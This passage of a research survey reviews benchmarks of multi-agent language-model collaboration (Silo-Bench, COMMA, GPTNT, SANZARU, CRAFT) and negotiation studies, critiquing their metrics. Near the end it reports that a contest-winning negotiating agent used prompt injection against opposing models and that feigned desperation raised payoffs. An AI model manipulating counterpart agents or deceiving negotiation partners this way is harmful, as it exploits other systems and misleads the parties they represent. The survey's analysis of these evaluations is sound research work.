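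| 10 | 76.7 / 51.3 | 73.3 / 22.0 | 60.0 / 9.0 |
| 20 | 63.3 / 48.0 | 36.7 / 14.0 | 43.3 / 7.0 |
| 50 | 33.3 / 18.0 | 30.0 / 6.0 | 26.7 / 0.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 / 10.0 | 13.3 / 5.0 | 10.0 / 0.0 |

Unlike MultiAgentBench's milestone score, these scores don't fall just because the group has more members. But the solo baseline also falls steeply as groups grow. On Level III tasks, the collaboration gap rises from 39 points for pairs to 51 for groups of five and ten, then shrinks to 10 for groups of 100, because at that size a single agent with all the data usually fails too. *Silo-Bench* instead reports the share of the solo baseline that the team loses, which reaches 100 percent. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that poor coordination causes the whole decline.

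The team scores in this comparison are also higher than the same model's scores elsewhere in the study. Pairs average 61.7 percent here and 34.4 percent in the main results, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs. If the lower figures are right, the gaps are wider than the table shows.

The experimenters treat the solo baseline as an upper bound, but a group could do better. A single agent looking for the maximum has to scan every number, whereas the agents in a group can each scan their own fragment and then compare the 100 candidates. Dividing the work like this is the main reason to use a large group on such a problem.

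### Whether agents fail to combine what they gather

*Silo-Bench* concludes that agents exchange information actively but fail to combine it into correct answers. The agents still often found a sensible pattern of communication. For example, when 20 DeepSeek agents looked for a maximum, nearly all sent their messages to agent 0. Some prompts hinted at this by asking whether the agents could identify a leader, but nobody told them which agent to choose.

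The evidence that agents fail to combine the information they gather is weaker. One argument is that DeepSeek averaged a partial score of 88 percent on Level I tasks but succeeded only 62 percent of the time, which the experimenters take to mean that agents had nearly all the information they needed. But the partial score at this level gives credit for answers close to the right one, and an agent that averages the data from 95 of 100 agents will usually be close despite missing five fragments. DeepSeek's partial scores also average 58.5 percent when grouped by level but 47.4 percent when grouped by channel, although both averages should cover the same runs.

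A classification of failures is more useful. Software and two human reviewers examined about 300 runs, of which 153 succeeded. A run could have more than one kind of failure.

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent submitted before it had enough data | 112 | One agent submitted a checksum after hearing from 28 of 100 agents |
| Agents submitted different answers | 90 | 49 agents answered 619 and one answered 631 |
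| An agent had all the data but calculated wrongly | 86 | One agent answered 619 when the count was 620 |

Agents often failed to combine information, but they more often submitted without waiting for it. If no successful run received a label, 148 runs failed, and about three quarters of those had an early submission. A calculation error occurred in 86 runs, 45 of which also had an early submission. In the other 41, or 28 percent of failed runs, an agent miscalculated with complete data and nobody had submitted too soon.

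One early or miscalculated answer is enough to cause disagreement. An agent that leaves early can also deprive the others of data or of a chance to correct its answer. In two successful runs that the experimenters describe, agents confirmed the answer with each other before submitting. A planning round before the data exchange raised DeepSeek's success by 7.3 points at Level II and 6.3 at Level III, but by only 1.4 at Level I.

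The experimenters also argue that leaders do harm on complex tasks. At Level III, no run succeeded when one agent received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages, while 33.3 percent of the other runs did. An agent collecting the data may have been overwhelmed, but leaders may also have emerged more often on harder tasks or in certain group sizes. Testing the claim would require assigning leaders at random. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests self-organisation more directly by turning classic distributed-computing problems, including leader election, into tasks for networks of agents.

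### When sorting is the only task

*When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) narrows the question to sorting. Its benchmark, MAS-BENCH, gives each agent a segment of a list of integers, and the group has to agree on the order of the whole list. Agents communicate by broadcasts, direct messages or a shared store in which they save values under named keys. Success drops sharply as the number of agents grows, even though sorting is trivial for an ordinary program. Yang and colleagues report averages over repeated runs of each setting, so a single lucky or unlucky run affects their results less than those from *Silo-Bench*. But the two benchmarks share five authors, so they are not fully independent.

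The persistent failures concern shared state, conventions and termination. A convention fails if, for example, one agent saves its segment under the key "part-3" and another looks for "segment3", so the second agent doesn't find data that is in the store. Agents might also disagree about whether to keep duplicates and produce correctly sorted lists that differ. Termination fails if some agents submit while others are still revising the list.

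The proposed remedy, CAMOC, has three parts that correspond roughly to these failures. Agents consider what the group needs when sharing information, exchange descriptions of their data early, and verify the result before making a single final commitment. For example, an early description might give the length of each segment so that every agent could check for missing numbers. Yang and colleagues found that CAMOC substantially improved both success and efficiency across models, and that it helped most when agents used the shared store. This fits the idea that agents needed agreed procedures, since a store holds data but provides no rules for using it. We can't tell from the combined result which of the three parts helped most.

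### Newer models and programmed communication

A newer model performs better in groups of up to ten. *QueenBee* (Tian, Yao and Cui, 2026) tested agents on 12 task types from *Silo-Bench*. With simple broadcasts, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a partial score of 79.2 percent in pairs and 70.8 percent in groups of ten, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 47.9 to 23.8 percent. These scores give credit for incomplete answers and cover fewer tasks, so they don't show how much success has risen since DeepSeek-V3.1. They also don't show whether the newer model would perform well with 50 or 100 agents.

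QueenBee gives decisions about communication to a planning model instead of the agents. The planner writes a program that specifies who sends what to whom, when, and with what instructions. Software tests the program on practice tasks, records why it failed, and gives that record to the planner for the next attempt. In groups of ten, the resulting programs raised GPT-OSS-120B's score to 51.7 percent and DeepSeek's to 83.7 percent, without any change to the models that did the work. Much of the shortfall with simple broadcasts was therefore avoidable. The programs changed both where data was sent and how agents were told to process it, so agents may have received more of what they needed, used it better, or both. With DeepSeek, an existing method called MaAS scored almost as high, at 82.5 percent.

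### Why hidden profiles suggest a different problem

On HiddenBench, Li and colleagues traced most failures to undisclosed facts, because agents nearly always chose correctly when forced to share what they knew. Babu and colleagues found something similar with newer models. Groups using their best method for drawing out private facts matched or beat a single agent with all the facts on 11 of 12 models, with an average gain of 13 percentage points. It seems odd that agents that combine facts this well would fail to combine numbers.

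Part of the explanation is that the tasks are difficult in different ways. In *Silo-Bench*, all the data is private, so there are no misleading shared facts to lead the group to stop early, as there are in a hidden profile. Once agents have shared what they know, a HiddenBench group only has to connect a few sentences, whereas a large group on a computing task has to calculate with dozens of fragments.

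The instructions also differ. *Silo-Bench* tells every agent that nobody has enough information to solve the task alone, a warning meant to prevent early answers, but its agents often submitted early anyway. HiddenBench normally gives no such warning, and adding a similar one helped only modestly. The instructions therefore probably explain less of the difference than the tasks do.

The amount of data matters even when every message arrives. Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, compactly coded table of 1,024 entries, and it read the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. The three errors were failures to use information it had received. With eight times as much room for reasoning, it was right in all 25 cases. Running out of context is unlikely to be the usual cause of errors in *Silo-Bench*, where DeepSeek agents used only 7.5 percent of their available context on average.

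The solo baselines suggest that as groups grow, dividing the data explains less of the failure and the difficulty of the calculation explains more. On Level III problems for five agents, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data succeeded 73.3 percent of the time and a team only 22 percent, so most team failures came from dividing the data. On problems for 100 agents, the single agent failed 90 percent of the time, so perfect disclosure would probably have helped little unless the agents also divided the calculation well. A direct test would repeat the forced-disclosure experiment, giving every agent all the fragments in the first round and then letting the group work as usual.

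## Cooperative puzzles where one agent sees and another holds the instructions

In the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes* (2015), one player sees a bomb covered in puzzles, and the other has the manual for defusing it but can't see the bomb. The first player can cut wires and press buttons but doesn't know which ones are safe. Knowledge of real bombs doesn't help because the rules are arbitrary, and the bomb explodes after a few mistakes, so the players can succeed reliably only by talking to each other.

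Unlike the members of a hidden-profile group, each player knows from the start what the other lacks. This is also true in AsymPuzl, but its agents can solve a puzzle by sending each other everything they know. A bomb and its manual contain too much detail for that, so the players have to ask and answer questions to find out which details matter.

*COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024) adapts the game for pairs of language agents. The solver sees the puzzle, and the expert has the manual. In one puzzle, the solver has to cut the correct wire. If there are three wires, the manual says to cut the second if none is red, otherwise the bottom one if it is white, otherwise the lowest blue one if there are at least two blue wires, and otherwise the bottom one.

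Suppose the wires are blue, red and blue from top to bottom. The solver should cut the third wire, but the pair can go wrong in several ways:

- The solver mistakes the red wire for orange. The expert applies the rules correctly to this description and tells it to cut the second wire.
- The solver describes the wires correctly, but the expert misapplies the rules.
- The expert says "cut the third wire" without explaining that the numbering starts at the top. The solver counts from the bottom and cuts the first wire.

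These failures of perception, reasoning and communication all end in a wrong cut. Later benchmarks tighten the design in different ways, partly to show which kind of failure is most common.

### Ten puzzles for a solver and an expert

COMMA has ten puzzles. Some need one correct action, while others take several steps, such as moving through a maze or spelling a password. The solver sees an image of the puzzle and a list of possible actions. Both agents can reread their conversation, and a game ends after ten turns or three mistakes. Ossowski and colleagues changed most of the original manuals so that models could not rely on having seen them in training.

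The metrics are the share of puzzles solved, partial success (which gives credit for completed steps), mistakes, conversation length and efficiency. The table shows partial success, in percent, from the 2025 revision for two models in self-play, a human solver working with a GPT-4o expert, and a solver that chooses actions at random.

| Puzzle | Human and GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-4o | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
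| Wire | 100 | 99 | 98 | 57 |
| Telehealth | 65 | 58 | 64 | 16 |
| Who | 90 | 73 | 72 | 44 |
| LED | 30 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Memory | 50 | 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Keypad | 60 | 31 | 27 | 18 |
| Password | 80 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour | 17 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Maze | 70 | 13 | 33 | 0 |
| ATM | 100 | 17 | 47 | 0 |
| Average of the ten scores | 66.2 | 43.8 | 41.6 | 18.8 |

COMMA reports an overall score of 53.98 percent for o4-mini, about ten points above its average across the ten puzzles. Ossowski and colleagues probably pooled all the games instead of averaging the puzzle scores. The error margins suggest that o4-mini played Wire, its best puzzle, about 100 times and each of the others about 30 times, and pooling those games gives about 54 percent. If each puzzle counts equally, o4-mini leads GPT-4o by about 2 points rather than 12. The results therefore provide little evidence that o4-mini, a reasoning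 model trained to think at length before answering, is the better collaborator.

The random solver is a baseline for how well a model can score without talking. Three random tries at three to six wires succeed about 55 percent of the time, even when choices can repeat, so a score of 60 on Wire is weak evidence of teamwork. Success on Password, Maze and ATM is better evidence because the random solver scores zero on them. Three of the open models scored below the random solver overall, including both open reasoning models. One of these, R1-OneVision, averaged only 0.18 conversation turns on Wire, so it usually cut a wire without asking the expert.

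Two puzzles also test whether the solver keeps personal details private, and GPT-4o often disclosed the PIN it was supposed to protect.

Ossowski and colleagues served as the human solvers and played each puzzle ten times. They had designed the puzzles, so their scores probably overstate what a newcomer could do. The comparison is still useful because GPT-4o was the expert in both the first and third columns. Replacing only the solver raised the average by about 25 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in seeing the puzzle, describing it and carrying out instructions. The human solvers did no better on LED, which requires multiplying letter values and taking remainders. On that puzzle, o4-mini scored twice as high as GPT-4o, as one would expect if calculation was the main obstacle.

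### An efficiency score that penalises reasoning

COMMA's efficiency score is meant to reward short but useful conversations. It combines the partial success rate, *P*, with a measure of conciseness, *C*:

*C* = 1/(1 + τ/1000), efficiency = 2*PC*/(*P* + *C*),

where τ is the average number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the agents use per puzzle. Both *P* and *C* have to be high for the efficiency score to be high.

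GPT-4o has an efficiency of 0.52 and a partial success rate of 0.417, which implies a conciseness of about 0.69, or about 450 tokens per puzzle. The best-performing model, o4-mini, has an efficiency of only 0.15, which implies roughly 10,000 tokens per puzzle. Ossowski and colleagues attribute this low score to the model's long reasoning, which suggests that the formula counts reasoning tokens.

The formula therefore counts private reasoning as communication. An agent that reasoned for 9,900 tokens and then sent a perfect 100-token message would score as badly as one that sent its partner 10,000 tokens of rambling. The random solver writes almost nothing and scores 0.32, more than twice o4-mini's score. The measure may be useful for comparing total token use, but a measure of communication would have to count only the messages the partner receives.

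### Classifying errors and removing memory

Ossowski and colleagues sorted errors into four classes:

- **Roleplay:** an agent acts as if it had its partner's role, such as an expert that claims to see the puzzle.
- **Misinterpretation:** the solver misreads the state of the puzzle.
- **Repetition loop:** the solver repeats an action that has already failed in the same situation.
- **Miscommunication:** an agent ignores what its partner told it.

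OpenAI's o1 assigned the classes as a judge. It found mostly miscommunication and misinterpretation in the conversations of both o4-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.2. Ossowski and colleagues suggest that training has taught these models to expect all the necessary information in the prompt, so they try to solve the puzzle alone. The judge agreed with human labels on 94 percent of about 50 conversations, but the researchers had refined its instructions on those same conversations, so it would probably be less accurate on new ones.

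They also tested whether GPT-4o used its record of the conversation. When each agent could see only the latest message, the overall score fell from 41.7 to 36.2 percent. More than half of that drop came from the maze, where partial success fell from 33 to 3 percent. Scores on LED and Password rose slightly. The record was essential for the maze but made little difference to most other puzzles, perhaps because GPT-4o made little use of it. The models' scores also levelled off after four or five turns, while the human solvers kept improving.

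### The original game in real time

COMMA's agents take turns and have no time limit. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) connects models to the original game. The Defuser receives screenshots of a three-dimensional bomb, which it can rotate, and chooses what to press or cut. The Expert receives the manual pages as text and images. Both agents run at the same time while the bomb's clock counts down, so long messages and slow decisions use up the team's time.

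The main test has ten missions from levels 2 and 3 of the game's seven difficulty levels. Each mission has three or four puzzles, for a total of 34. Five models played the missions in self-play: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 and InternVL 3.5. None completed a mission, and together the five teams solved 15 puzzles. Ten pairs of people completed an average of 2.8 missions and 20.8 puzzles. The worst pair solved 18 puzzles, more than all the models combined.

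Parekh and colleagues caution that this is a reference point rather than a controlled comparison. People talked while models typed, and speech lets a player interrupt or start acting before a sentence is finished. But models produce text much faster than people type, can keep the whole manual and conversation in view, and don't confuse words that sound alike. Speech may therefore explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

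Results with the clock paused support this. In that version, the game stops while the models generate text and advances about three seconds for each Defuser turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 completed one mission each, and the other three models completed none. Too many mistakes caused half of the failures, compared with 34 percent in real time, and the rest came from running out of time. Pausing the clock let teams act more, but often on wrong conclusions.

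A larger problem for interpreting the scores is that Parekh and colleagues turned off extended reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they couldn't turn it off. Models could still write some thoughts before each action, but thoughts and action together had to fit in 1,000 tokens. In early tests with extended reasoning, models used more than 4,000 tokens per turn, which took about a minute, or between a fifth and a third of the time available for a mission. Turning it off was therefore reasonable in real time, since teams would otherwise get only a few turns. Extended reasoning would have used no game time with the clock paused, but they turned it off there too, to treat all models alike, because some of the software did not support limits on reasoning. The paused results probably understate what the models could do.

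### One puzzle at a time

To find out what made the missions so hard, Parekh and colleagues also tested bombs that each had only one puzzle. They made ten bombs for each of 11 puzzle types and ran the same 110 bombs under several conditions. The table gives the percentage defused.

| Model | Pair, real time | Pair, clock paused | One agent with the manual, paused | One agent without the manual, paused |
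|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 39.1 | 40.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2 | 38.2 | 34.5 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5 | 20.9 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 4.5 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 24.5 | 11.8 |
| Average | 9.5 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 16.9 |

Pausing the clock raised the average score from 9.5 to 24.4 percent. Giving one agent both the bomb and the manual raised it only to 25.1 percent, a collaboration gap of less than one point. Because most models did better alone, Parekh and colleagues conclude that the communication channel causes errors. But they compare each model's score alone with its average score as Defuser across all partners, including weak ones. Compared with self-play, only Qwen3.5 improved by more than one bomb when working alone, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse.

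Single agents failed on three quarters of the bombs, so the small gap doesn't mean that the pairs communicated well. The average gap is also small because single agents did better than pairs on some puzzles and worse on others. On the simple wire puzzle, single agents succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for self-play pairs, probably because they didn't have to ask about wires they couldn't see. On the memory puzzle, which depends on earlier button presses, single agents succeeded 24 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for pairs. The agents see only the current and previous images, so a single agent that doesn't take notes can lose the earlier steps. Pairs probably did better because the Defuser reported each step to its partner, which created a written record.

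### Knowledge from training and different partners

Players have discussed the game online since 2015, and models may have learned parts of its manual in training. To check, Parekh and colleagues tested agents that had neither the manual nor a partner. These agents defused 16.9 percent of the bombs, compared with 2.7 percent for an agent choosing at random. GPT-5.2 solved all ten simple wire puzzles alone, but only six when paired with an Expert that could read the manual. On the complicated wire puzzle, agents without the manual averaged a 36 percent success rate, three times that of pairs in self-play.

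A pair's success in this benchmark could therefore come partly from the Defuser's memory of the game rather than communication, and a pair could fail because the Defuser followed its memory instead of its partner. The Experts seem to have depended more on the manual. When asked which action the rules required, they answered 58 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly with the manual and 22 percent without it, about the same as guessing. Perhaps models remember what to do only when they see a picture of the puzzle. COMMA's changed manuals and randomly generated rules, which Parekh and colleagues suggest for future versions, reduce the problem of models remembering the game.

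They also tested every combination of the five models as Defuser and Expert, with the clock paused. Success ranged from 6.4 to 40.9 percent, averaging 24.4 percent in self-play and 20.0 percent in cross-play. Both conditions use each model equally often in each role, but self-play pairs the strongest model with itself, which can raise the average if a team needs both players to do well. The difference is therefore weak evidence that a model communicates better with a copy of itself than with a different model.

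Success depended more on the Defuser than on the Expert. Average success ranged from 8.9 to 31.5 percent across Defusers and from 15.5 to 28.0 percent across Experts. InternVL 3.5, for instance, did badly as a Defuser with every partner. In more than a quarter of its attempts to interact with a puzzle, it chose a label that was not on the screen, an error no Expert could fix.

### Agents that cannot hear, speak or see

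Li, An and Du (2026), in *SANZARU*, removed the need for vision and made communication harder. Their benchmark, released in October 2026, adapts the party game *BOMBANANA!* for three agents. The simulator describes the bomb in text and enforces these limits:

- **Deaf** sees the bomb and can speak and gesture, but it can't hear or touch the bomb.
- **Mute** has the manual and can hear and see gestures, but it can only reply with gestures.
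- **Blind** can hear, speak, gesture and cut wires, but it can't see colours or gestures.

A gesture consists of one or more of 42 hand symbols that have no fixed meaning. The agents first have to agree on what the symbols stand for. Suppose the light is green, the wires are yellow, green and red, and the manual says to cut the red wire when the light is green. A successful team might proceed as follows:

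1. Deaf describes the light and the wires aloud, and says that the number of raised fingers will give the wire's position.
2. Mute looks up the rule and raises three fingers.
3. Deaf tells Blind to cut wire 3.
4. Blind cuts it.

The answer has to pass through Deaf because Mute can't speak and Blind can't see gestures. A wrong cut ends the game. The team also loses if it takes too long, and the agents don't know how many rounds they have.

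The benchmark has 120 bombs in seven families. Li and colleagues tested seven models in self-play on 72 of them, three times each. Gemini-3.8-Flash defused 86 percent, GLM-5.3-Flash 63 percent, GPT-5.6-Terra 55 percent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 49 percent, GPT-5.6-Luna 41 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 29 percent and Qwen-3.8-Flash 20 percent. They did not test the most capable models available or include a human baseline.

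In a solo baseline, one GPT-5.6-Luna agent had the bomb, the manual and the wire cutters. It defused 90 percent of the bombs, so the collaboration gap was 49 points. The table gives the results for the simpler variants in each family.

| Family | Main difficulty | Team | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Passing a fact through all three agents | 74.1% | 96.3% |
| Carving | Describing a symbol that has no name | 44.4% | 100% |
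| Flashing Light | Choosing an answer that will still be right when Blind cuts | 27.8% | 100% |
| Flashback | Remembering flashes that disappear from the agents' history | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Shuffle Wires | Noticing that the wires have moved | 83.3% | 100% |
| Haystack | Ignoring irrelevant parts | 38.9% | 100% |
| Bait | Ignoring false instructions on the bomb | 33.3% | 100% |

GPT-5.6-Luna could nearly always solve the puzzle alone in every family except Flashback, where a single agent also loses the early flashes unless it keeps notes. In the other families, therefore, most of its teams' failures came from dividing the information and the roles.

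The limited channel can't explain most of GPT-5.6-Luna's losses, because Gemini-3.8-Flash teams defused 86 percent of the same bombs with the same gestures and time limits. Li and colleagues measured a solo baseline only for GPT-5.6-Luna, so the gap between solo and team performance is unknown for the other models.

GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded less often when the hints were more detailed. Its success rate was 40.7 percent both without hints and with vague ones, 30.1 percent when the hints described what the team needed, and 20.8 percent when they named the routes and prescribed an opening move. Wrong actions became less common, but timeouts roughly doubled. The teams seem to have followed the procedure too slowly, although a better procedure might have worked.

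### Codes made of gestures

The teams' codes carry very different amounts of information over the same channel. The simplest code has one gesture for yes and another for no. Deaf asks about one wire per round, which is easy to understand but too slow for a bomb with many wires. A more common code assigns one symbol to each wire. Another repeats a symbol to give a number, which even Blind can follow because it receives one blank for each symbol.

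Some agents used Morse code. In one game, a GPT-5.6-Terra agent playing Mute spelled out "GREEN ORANGE BLUE" in 50 gestures without first agreeing on the code with its partner. The partner recognised the pattern, and the team defused the bomb in three rounds. This worked because both agents already knew Morse code. A team of different models might find it harder to settle on a code.

A message that contains everything the team needs can still fail if the receiver doesn't know the code. Another GPT-5.6-Terra agent, playing Mute, encoded the manual's whole table in 21 gestures but recorded the scheme only in its private reasoning, which Deaf could not see. Deaf read the gestures as letters spelling "THE" and spent the remaining rounds asking for more.

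### Why the teams lost

Li and colleagues classified all 771 lost games by the one error whose correction would have won the game. Communication errors, such as having no shared code or leaving out a fact, accounted for about 60 percent. Reasoning errors, such as misreading the manual, accounted for about 25 percent. In the remaining 14 percent or so, an agent hesitated despite having the right answer or acted before it had one.

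The share of losses caused by failed communication varied with ability. It was about 75 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen-3.8-Flash, often because the team never established a code. It was only 30 percent for Gemini-3.8-Flash, whose teams more often communicated successfully and then reached a wrong answer.

Three copies of Claude Opus 5 assigned the classes independently, and all three agreed on 616 games. A fourth copy settled most of the disagreements, and a person reviewed nearly all of its decisions, but nobody checked the unanimous cases. Copies of one model can make the same mistake, so their agreement shows that they applied the definitions consistently but is weaker evidence that they identified the right cause.

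The simulator's records are more reliable. They show that agents spoke to Deaf or gestured to Blind in 19 percent of the games they lost and 11 percent of the games they won, although their instructions explained who could receive speech and who could receive gestures. Teams often recovered from these mistakes.

### Building from partial views

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a building task to examine communication. Three director agents each see one side of a three-dimensional structure of coloured blocks and tell a fourth agent, the builder, how to reproduce it. All of the information is in text, and the builder sees only the blocks already in place. To reduce the effect of the builder's ability on the results, the experimenters always used GPT-4o-mini as the builder and showed it up to five moves that would bring the structure closer to its target.

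Fifteen models served as directors on 20 structures. The progress score averages the share of correct blocks with two measures of overlap and colour. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.675, but the small open model Mistral-7B reached 0.631 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.285. As a group, the proprietary models made less progress than the open models, averaging 0.387 compared with 0.525, even though a model judge rated both their private reasoning and their individual messages higher.

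Nath and colleagues trace the difference to instructions to remove blocks. Directors that paid close attention to their own view often noticed something wrong and asked the builder to remove a block. Several directors might each ask for a different correction. A needless removal uses at least two of the 20 turns, one to remove the block and one to put it back. Across the 15 models, excess removals accounted for about 61 percent of the variation in progress.

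This is a plausible way for accurate individual messages to make a team worse, but the set-up may exaggerate the effect. The builder started each turn with a list of useful moves, so it could make progress even if the directors' messages were too vague to follow. Clear but mistaken instructions to remove a block could do more damage than vague ones. The model judge was also GPT-4o-mini, and nobody compared its ratings with human ones, so the higher ratings are weak evidence that the proprietary models communicated better.

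### Separating perception, reasoning and communication

Parekh and colleagues tested these abilities separately, starting with 640 multiple-choice questions about screenshots of the bomb. The models averaged 89 percent on reading text, 78 percent on identifying colours and 46 percent on counting. On separate questions about the manual, the models found the right action 58 percent of the time. A single mistake can ruin a game, so errors at these rates would cause many failures even if the agents communicated perfectly.

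The individual scores did not predict teamwork well. Gemini 3 Flash had the best average on both sets of questions, but with the clock paused it defused only about half as many single-puzzle bombs as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some skills also belong to more than one category. If an agent is told to "press the blue button" and there are two, it has to see both, realise that the description fits either, and decide to ask which one its partner meant. When questions about the bomb had no unique answer, the models recognised this only 7 percent of the time, and an agent with the same weakness might press one of the buttons without asking.

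Sanzaru removes the visual part, and its large collaboration gap is good evidence that communication can fail even when a model can easily solve the puzzle. Separating communication from reasoning is harder. Li and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for three of their seven models to save money. Qwen-3.8-Flash's success rate was 20.4 percent without extended reasoning, 30.6 percent with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens per response, and 59.7 percent with no separate limit. At 59.7 percent, it would have ranked third instead of last. The ranking of the seven models is therefore a poor guide to how well they communicate under equal conditions.

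The same experiment shows that extra reasoning prevents some failures that look like communication problems. Without extended reasoning, Qwen-3.8-Flash lost 172 games, and the judges blamed communication for about 75 percent of them, or roughly 130. With unlimited reasoning, it lost only 87. Even if communication caused all 87 losses, that would be about 40 fewer communication failures than before. Inventing a code, working out what a partner can perceive and deciding what to say all require reasoning. A label such as "no shared code" identifies where a conversation broke down, but the remedy may be more reasoning rather than better training in communication.

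Changing one ability at a time is more informative than labelling failures afterwards. GPTNT's software produces an exact text description of each bomb, which Parekh and colleagues withheld from the models to keep the task visual. Giving the Defuser that description would remove most perception errors while leaving the manual with the Expert. Repeating the test with extended reasoning turned on, and with one agent holding both the description and the manual, would show how much of the remaining failure comes from dividing the information between two agents.

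## Negotiation experiments with private values

Unlike partners in a puzzle, negotiating agents may benefit from withholding information. A single team score also can't show how well each side did, so experimenters record several results for every negotiation. An agent can do well on one and badly on another.

### Measuring a deal

Suppose a product costs a seller 40 to supply and is worth 70 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 60. The surplus is 30, of which the seller gets 20 and the buyer 10. Any other agreed price would have created the same surplus, so the price affects only how they split it. When agents bargain over one price, a higher score for the seller means a lower score for the buyer.

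The main measures are:

- **Agreement rate:** how often the agents reach a deal. A high rate is good only if a deal can benefit both sides. If the product were worth 35 to the buyer, the right result would be no deal.
- **Surplus captured:** the total gain as a share of the largest possible gain.
- **Division:** the share of the surplus that each side gets.
- **Loss-making deals:** how often an agent accepts terms that are worse for its owner than no deal. Economists call the avoidance of such deals individual rationality.
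- **Rounds to agreement:** how long the agents take. If each round of delay destroys a tenth of the remaining value, a deal in the third round leaves only 24.3 of the original 30.
- **False statements:** how often an agent says something untrue about its position.

Deals in which one side loses need a separate count because the total gain doesn't show whether either side lost. At a price of 75, the buyer loses 5 and the seller gains 35, but their total gain is still 30, which is the full surplus.

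Lying about a private value is different from concealing it. A seller with a cost of 40 is lying if it claims it can't go below 55, but not if it refuses to name its cost. Refusing is often rational, since a buyer that knew the cost might offer 41 and wait for the seller to accept.

When agents negotiate over more than one issue, they can also miss deals that would be better for both. Suppose one issue is worth 8 points to the first agent and 2 to the second, and another is worth 2 to the first and 8 to the second. If the agents split each issue evenly, both get 5 points. If each takes the issue it values more, both get 8. The two deals are equally fair, but the even split yields a combined total of only 10 of the 16 available points.

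An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The even split is not Pareto efficient because both sides prefer the trade. But giving both issues to one side is, even though that side gets 10 points and the other gets 0, because any gain for the loser would lower the winner's score. Pareto efficiency therefore doesn't guarantee a fair division or the largest total.

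### The first benchmarks

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a teaching exercise in which six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. They have to settle five issues, which allow 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a secret minimum total score. A deal succeeds if it satisfies at least five parties, including the one proposing the project and the one funding it. About 55 of the 720 deals (about 8 percent) meet this condition.

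After 24 turns, the proposer makes a final offer. GPT-4 agents succeeded 25 percent of the time without structured reasoning and 81 percent with the best prompt. Without instructions to infer the other parties' preferences, success fell to 60 percent. GPT-3.5 agents never exceeded 20 percent, and about a fifth of their proposals fell below their own minimum. With the best prompt, the GPT-4 proposer suggested an acceptable deal at some point in every game, but in the games that failed, it had moved away from that deal by its final offer.

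The proposer might also succeed by guessing what the others want, since each agent knows the story and an environmental group's preferences are not hard to predict. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a baseline in which the agents do not communicate. They also added a measure of how unequally a deal treats the parties, and reran the games with GPT-4o mini and open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters struggled to follow the required format, while larger open models performed close to the level of proprietary ones.

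*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could find trades like the one in the two-issue example. Each agent had a private payoff table, and both scored zero if they failed to settle any issue. On two contested issues that the agents valued differently, an even split would give each a score of 0.50. The five models that later played each other averaged only 0.52 to 0.56 in self-play when they reached a deal, so they barely benefited from their different priorities.

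Self-play can't show which model bargains better over a single contested issue, because the same model plays both sides and its average share is always one half. In cross-play, GPT-3.5 took 61 percent of the payoff in the single-issue negotiations it settled, while GPT-4, the stronger model in most other respects, took 46 percent. Davidson and colleagues point out that self-play can overestimate a cooperative model that others would exploit.

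*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the *NegotiationArena* platform, shows how the choice of score can change the winner. In one game, two agents negotiate how to divide $100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. An instruction to be cunning and insulting helped a GPT-4 agent that started with no money win 82 percent of the games that had a winner. Its average payoff was still about $49, roughly the same as without the instruction, because more of its negotiations ended without a deal, and the win rate excludes those games.

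Pretending to be desperate was more profitable. It raised payoffs by 20 percent against an ordinary GPT-4 agent, so a benchmark that scores only payoffs can reward deception. In a sale on the same platform, the object was worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, and neither knew the other's value. GPT-4 buyers paid only 41 on average. But in a fifth of its sales, GPT-3.5 misunderstood the task and treated its production cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to get.

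### A contest between prompts

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In a round robin of about 120,000 negotiations, the agents bargained over the sale of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions.

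GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, and in the rental and job negotiations they earned more points overall. They earned less per deal than colder agents, while dominant agents earned more. The warm agents' lower earnings per deal may partly reflect selection, because they also close difficult deals that other agents would have abandoned, and those deals may be worth less. Warmth was not randomly assigned, so warmer prompts may also have been better in other ways.

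The winning agent combined conventional negotiation preparation with techniques specific to language models, such as prompt injection, in which an agent writes a message that the other model may treat as an instruction. A high score in such a contest can therefore reflect a security flaw in the opponent as well as bargaining skill.

### A supply contract with hidden demand

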